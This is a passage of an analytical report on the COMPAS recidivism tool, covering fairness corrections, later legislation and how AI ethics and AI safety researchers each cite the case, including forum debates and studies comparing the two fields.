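The report considers three main corrections. A developer can equalise false positive rates, the standard behind ProPublica's complaint, or calibrate the scores within each group, which is close to Northpointe's defence. A developer can also map the causes of reoffending, decide which may legitimately affect a score, and remove the influence of the rest, but this requires a good understanding of those causes. Since no tool can satisfy every standard, the Partnership advised against using one that does extremely badly on either error rates or calibration, and suggested comparing the results of several corrections.

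Critics of such corrections object that they make predictions less accurate, so that courts release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tested this objection on ProPublica's data in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (*Indiana Law Journal*, 2025). Because COMPAS's formula is secret, they trained an ordinary statistical model as a stand-in. They then made a series of adjusted versions, the last of which labelled Black and non-Black people high-risk at almost the same rate.

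On the usual measure, the objection held up. Accuracy fell by 30.93 per cent for Black people and 4.51 per cent for everyone else. When the researchers compared the predictions with two years of follow-up records, they found these numbers of errors:

| | Black, original model | Black, adjusted model | Non-Black, original model | Non-Black, adjusted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled high-risk | 63 | 2 | 27 | 1 |
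| Wrongly labelled low-risk | 107 | 250 | 124 | 171 |

The adjustment almost eliminated false alarms, but more than doubled the number of Black reoffenders the model missed. Total errors rose from 170 to 252 for Black people and from 151 to 172 for others. The adjusted model therefore seems to have made the two groups equal largely by labelling hardly anyone high-risk.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai do not dispute the loss, but they argue that it measures the wrong thing, because the records show who was rearrested and not who committed a crime. If arrests exaggerate the danger that Black defendants pose, a model that predicts arrests less well may predict crimes just as well or better. They cite research on unequal policing, including an estimate that Black people make up 29 per cent of drug arrests but only 12.5 per cent of illegal drug users.

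This is a good reason to distrust the 31 per cent figure as a measure of harm to public safety, but it does not show that there is no harm. The adjustment equalised the two groups' rates of high-risk labels regardless of the actual bias in arrests, which is the right correction only if the groups pose equal risk. The paper acknowledges that a correction could go too far or not far enough, and that it avoids harming public safety only if it removes no more than the bias in the arrest data. Nobody has measured that bias for the people in ProPublica's file. The drug figures are also weak evidence about violent crime, for which Beck and Blumstein found arrests much more reliable. There is therefore a trade-off when predicting rearrest, but it is not known whether there is one when predicting crime.

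A fairer score may also do little good if judges use it unevenly. In a study of sentencing in Virginia that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai discuss, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24 per cent longer than those of white defendants with the same risk score.

### Could a better tool ever be good enough?

The Partnership on AI reported, without giving a count, that an "overwhelming majority" of the experts it consulted agreed that existing tools were not ready for use in detaining anyone without an individual hearing. The experts disagreed about whether the tools could ever be improved enough. Some thought that adequate data might never exist. Others raised problems that better data would not solve, such as whether a court may jail one person because of what similar people have done. In a separate statement, 115 civil rights and technology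 policy organisations said that a court should detain someone before trial only after a hearing on the evidence.

People disagreed partly about what to compare the tools with. A tool that isn't perfectly fair may still be better than a judge's unaided guess or a bail system that jails people for being poor. But most participants in the Partnership on AI's discussions preferred to compare the tools with other possible reforms, such as court reminders or help with transport. That is a harder test, because a tool can improve on cash bail and still be a poor use of money. The Partnership accepted that courts might reasonably use scores to release more people automatically, but never to detain them automatically.

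Arnold Ventures, a leading supporter of risk assessment and the philanthropy behind a widely used pretrial tool called the Public Safety Assessment, gave a surprisingly friendly response. Its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019), published within about a week, agreed with the report's principles but maintained that validated tools could reduce racial bias in courtrooms. Arnold Ventures also pointed out that it had published its tool's factors and formula and had stressed training and judges' discretion. Publishing the formula answers much of the complaint about secrecy but not the complaint about arrest data, which the statement did not address.

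Senate Bill 10 never took effect. It would have put California's bail bonds industry out of business, and the industry paid for a campaign to repeal it. The state suspended the law until a referendum, and voters rejected it in November 2020. Because the industry funded the campaign, the result is poor evidence that doubts about algorithms persuaded the public. The vote also left California with cash bail, which many critics of risk assessment wanted to abolish too.

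### Legislation and continued use

Lawmakers continued to adopt risk assessment after ProPublica published its findings. In 2018, Congress passed the First Step Act, which required the Attorney General to develop a system for classifying federal prisoners by their risk of reoffending. In 2019, Idaho addressed secrecy, one of the complaints about COMPAS, in House Bill 118, which the Partnership on AI cited as an attempt to mandate transparency. This overlap does not show that Idaho's legislators were responding to ProPublica.

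COMPAS is still in use. Wisconsin judges could still consult it after Loomis, and in 2024 Engel and colleagues listed Wisconsin among five states where judges receive its predictions. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai called it "widely used" in 2025, and equivant still sells it. In 2026 researchers published a validation study of COMPAS at a county jail in New Mexico. Wisconsin's judges were already using the scores before the state had completed a local check of this kind.

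## Why do both AI ethics and AI safety writers cite COMPAS?

Writers on AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination and unaccountable decisions, cite COMPAS to show that software already in use hurts people. Writers on AI safety, who study misuse and loss of control of capable systems, cite it as an early case of a machine optimising something other than what people wanted. Neither argument depends on the case as much as its fame suggests, but both groups used it early. In October 2016, five months after ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, two researchers cited its finding in an essay against dwelling on the dangers of future AI. Two years later, an article urging people to take those dangers more seriously also cited it.

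### A harm that had already happened

Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo published *There is a blind spot in AI research* in *Nature* in 2016, after helping to organise four White House workshops on AI. According to the summary above the essay, fears about future AI are distracting researchers from "the real risks of deployed systems".

Crawford and Calo's essay would lose little without COMPAS. Only one sentence covers ProPublica's investigation, giving its headline finding on false positives, and the essay does not mention Northpointe's reply, which was already public. Crawford and Calo also cite a 2013 study in which Google searches for first names common among Black people were 25 per cent more likely to bring up adverts for a criminal-records search, and discuss "heat maps" that Chicago police used to identify likely participants in shootings. A study had found that the heat maps made certain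 people more likely to be targeted by police but did not reduce crime.

ProPublica's finding is evidence that deployed systems do harm, but it has no bearing on the other half of the thesis, that fear of future AI draws attention away from that harm. On that point, Crawford and Calo observe only that hypothetical cases had dominated public debate, and they give no figures on research time or money. Their essay is also milder than its summary. Thought experiments, including those about machines that destroy humanity, appear in it as one of three valuable but insufficient responses to worries about AI.

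Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to study a system's effects on everyone it touches, from conception to regulation, and to ask whether anyone should build it at all. Narayanan made a similar complaint about COMPAS nine years later.

The charge of distraction has since become standard. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) summarises it as the claim that a focus on unlikely catastrophes diverts talent, funding and attention from harms that already fall mostly on marginalised groups. Critics call the result "deferred justice" because equality has to wait until the speculative risks are dealt with.

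### An argument about one sentence

On 21 December 2018, the news site Vox published *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, an introduction to AI risk by the journalist Kelsey Piper. Piper (2018) used nine questions to explain why some researchers think advanced AI could endanger human existence. The EA Handbook (2020), an introductory reading list for the effective altruism movement, later included the article in its unit on AI.

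Readers discussed the article in an Effective Altruism Forum thread with the same title, *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*. Much of the discussion concerned the article's only sentence about racial discrimination by algorithms. That sentence linked to another Vox article, which in turn linked to ProPublica's.

One commenter praised the article but thought ProPublica had misled its readers twice. The first complaint, which was correct, was that ProPublica had compared COMPAS's accuracy to a coin flip. Fifty per cent is the right benchmark only if half of all defendants reoffend. In ProPublica's data 45 per cent did, so someone who flagged defendants at random would have been right 45 per cent of the time, against 61 per cent for COMPAS.

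The other complaint was that the gap in false positives is "true, but in a trivial sense", because any unbiased algorithm will produce one when base rates differ. This is too strong because it relies on Northpointe's definition of "unbiased". The commenter's worked example also used a different measure from ProPublica's. The commenter supposed that 30 per cent of white people are labelled high-risk and that 40 per cent of those do not reoffend, so 12 per cent of all white people are wrongly labelled. ProPublica's false positive rate is the share wrongly labelled among only the people who did not reoffend. In Broward County, COMPAS wrongly flagged 22 per cent of all Black defendants and 14 per cent of all white defendants, which looks much less alarming than ProPublica's 45 and 23 per cent.

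Another commenter showed why equal accuracy is not enough, using the example of a tool that never uses race but releases everyone in one group and detains everyone in another. If 40 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second would reoffend, the tool is right 60 per cent of the time for both. But all its mistakes in the first group are releasing people who go on to reoffend, while all its mistakes in the second are jailing people needlessly. The commenter thought ProPublica had been highly effective in starting the debate, and that people should know the article but also get pointers to the later research.

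A third reader welcomed the sentence because it gave the case for AI risk more "legitimacy" with Vox's centre-left audience. Others objected that they would rather earn legitimacy with true arguments. The third reader was unusually frank about the rhetorical value of COMPAS to people worried about AI, but this is one reader's view, not evidence of Piper's motives.

Another reply gave a better reason for using the example. Its writer, apparently Piper since they offered to replace the article's links, argued that people want less reoffending but also want courts not to judge anyone by skin colour. They will give up some predictive power for this, much as they do when they require the police to get a warrant. Nobody builds that second wish into the classifier, the writer argued, so it is "genuinely exhibiting unintended behavior".

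One participant on the forum disagreed, arguing that legal safeguards have practical purposes because lawyers make verdicts more accurate and warrants spare people needless searches. On this view, race is so closely correlated with other traits that a court cannot ignore it without also ignoring relevant evidence. One reply was that courts depend on public trust, and that people who think the system is unfair will be less willing to report crimes or testify. By then the argument had moved from whether the software did what people wanted to what they ought to want.

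### COMPAS as a small alignment problem

Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) places cases like COMPAS and the dangers of advanced AI in one story. Polhemus (2020), in *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning*, describes the book's subject as the "ethical and even existential risks" of systems that act in unwanted ways, and notes praise from Cathy O'Neil, who had welcomed the first FAT/ML workshop. Christian defines the alignment problem as how to ensure that AI models "capture our norms and values", understand what people mean and do what they want. A review in the *Journal of the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law*, also titled *The Alignment Problem*, quotes this definition and lists fairness among the topics of the opening chapters. According to a summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, the later parts cover systems that learn by reward and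 the difficulty of choosing the right reward.

Christian gives a conciliatory account of the 2016 dispute. In a passage quoted in SuperSummary's study guide, he writes that by the end of July ProPublica had conceded that Northpointe's claims were true and that COMPAS was calibrated. ProPublica's technical reply, which used likelihood ratios, was less conciliatory.

In the alignment reading, a court wants several things from a risk score: fewer crimes, few people jailed needlessly, equal treatment of the races, and a decision that the defendant can contest. Nobody can write all of this down as a formula, so developers pick something that the records do contain, usually a new arrest or charge, and look for the formula that predicts it best. A racial disparity can then arise even if no programmer is racist, because the target leaves out part of what people care about.

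The impossibility result makes the problem harder. Even if a developer could list everything people want, predictive parity and equal error rates would still conflict, so somebody would have to choose between them. Doria's summary calls this an "irreconcilable collision of values", which slightly overstates the mathematical result, since the conflict depends on unequal base rates.

The conflict between ProPublica's and Northpointe's fairness standards is an imperfect analogy for the dangers of advanced AI. Safety researchers mostly worry about dangers that grow as systems become more capable, whereas this conflict disappears when prediction becomes perfect. The problem with arrest data is a better analogy, because a perfect predictor of arrests would meet both standards while reproducing every bias in whom the police arrest.

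### Can a fixed score be misaligned?

An obvious objection is that COMPAS has no goals. It uses a fixed formula to turn a person's record and answers into a number, and then a human decides what to do. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) outlines the usual argument that advanced AI is dangerous in its own right. More capable systems will pursue longer-term goals without supervision, those goals may conflict with human interests, and many different goals would give a system reason to accumulate resources. COMPAS is not evidence for any of these steps. The forum reply blurred the difference between a formula and a system with goals when it described a classifier that will "keep trying to find proxies for race". A formula doesn't try to find anything, but gives weight to whatever predicted the outcome in past data.

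It is also doubtful that the behaviour was unintended, since the score was largely aligned with Northpointe's own standard, predictive parity. Roytburg and Miller observe that safety researchers often blame failures on a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers ask whose values and interests the objective represents. The ethics researchers' question is more useful for COMPAS because the people in dispute wanted different things.

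Institutions also caused much of the trouble. A better objective would not have stopped Wisconsin's judges from using the score at sentencing, Northpointe from keeping the formula secret, or the police from choosing whom to arrest.

The objection works against anyone who presents COMPAS as a small-scale version of an AI that escapes control. It is weaker against the more modest claim that people struggle to specify what they want from a machine. That claim can hold even if the finished tool has no goals, because the optimising happens when the developer fits the formula.

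Crawford and Calo's essay contains a good example of this. Researchers had trained a model to predict which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most situations but recommended sending patients with asthma home, although they are at high risk. The hospital had always moved such patients straight to intensive care, so its records rarely showed them needing further care. Crawford and Calo used the case to argue that researchers must study hospital guidelines as well as software. A safety researcher could equally use it to show what happens when a model learns from the wrong target. Both readings would be correct, and fixing the model requires someone who knows how the hospital produced its records.

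The choice of reading still matters for policy. If the only fault in COMPAS was its objective, a developer could fix the objective and courts could keep using it. Under the institutional reading, it may be wrong for courts to detain people based on predictions at all.

### One field or two?

Three recent studies address the division between safety and ethics research, but none measures the influence of COMPAS. The two that count papers, by Roytburg and Miller and by Silva and Oduro, do not cite ProPublica's article, which suggests that people can now argue about this division without referring to it.

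Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the division between AI ethics and AI safety is a mistake. They propose that AI safety includes any research "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". They argue that many safety researchers would agree with this definition if asked, but in practice treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal and reserve the word "safety" for catastrophes caused by future systems. The label affects who collaborates, what researchers read and whom politicians treat as experts. Under the proposed definition, a study that tries to stop a court from wrongly jailing people because of COMPAS is safety research, but a paper that uses the COMPAS data only to test a new algorithm might not be.

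The paper makes a conceptual argument about which definition would be best, so it does not establish how researchers behave. Its definition is also too broad to help a funder decide which harms to tackle first. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would answer that funders should judge each project on its merits, which is reasonable but does not settle the original dispute over priorities.

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship among AI safety and AI ethics researchers. They used keyword lists and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled each author by the keywords in their papers and mapped who had written with whom, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Of the ties between authors, 83.1 per cent linked two safety authors or two ethics authors.

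The two communities are probably separate, but the figure exaggerates the separation. Co-authors' labels are based partly on the paper they share, which makes them more likely to be put in the same camp. Roytburg and Miller's statistical checks, which shuffle the labels or rewire the ties at random, do not correct for this. Just over half of the 4,564 authors in the network had a mixed record, so the camps are less uniform than the figure suggests. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors sat on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the camps, which the paper presents as a sign of fragility, but the share was still 53 per cent when the labels were shuffled. The data also leave out journals and preprints, and people can read and use each other's work without writing together.

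Silva and Oduro measured how much each field publishes. They had language models classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences:

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics papers | 318 (about 5%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |

Safety research overtook ethics research, but the ethics share of all papers stayed between 5 and 7 per cent throughout. These totals give little support to the view that safety research has crowded out ethics research, although they do not show how much ethics research might otherwise have grown, and they do not cover funding or political attention.

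Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers dealt with interpretability (working out how models function inside), red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 of 2,182 dealt mainly with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, so the safety papers were not mostly about catastrophe either. Only eight mentioned race, and none made it central.

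Some of this follows from how Silva and Oduro defined safety. They chose a narrow definition, which puts most work on social bias in language models under ethics. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, most of the ethics papers would have counted as safety, and neither field would have overtaken the other. To get round this, Silva and Oduro also checked the vocabulary of each abstract, whatever its category. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in the language of safety. Even papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training harmed speakers of African American English presented the harm as an ethical issue.

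The models classified papers using only titles and abstracts, so they missed anything mentioned only later in a paper. A second model's labels agreed only moderately, after correcting for chance, on which papers had safety or ethics as a real aim. One author settled the disagreements alone.

AI companies use something close to this narrow definition in their safety frameworks, which set out when a dangerous capability requires extra safeguards. Silva and Oduro report that most of these frameworks have no threshold for racial discrimination, including in criminal justice. The two exceptions they name are Nvidia's, under which an independent ethics committee reviews "unlawful discrimination at scale," and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. Under most of the others, a model with the error rates that ProPublica found in Broward County would not trigger any safeguard.
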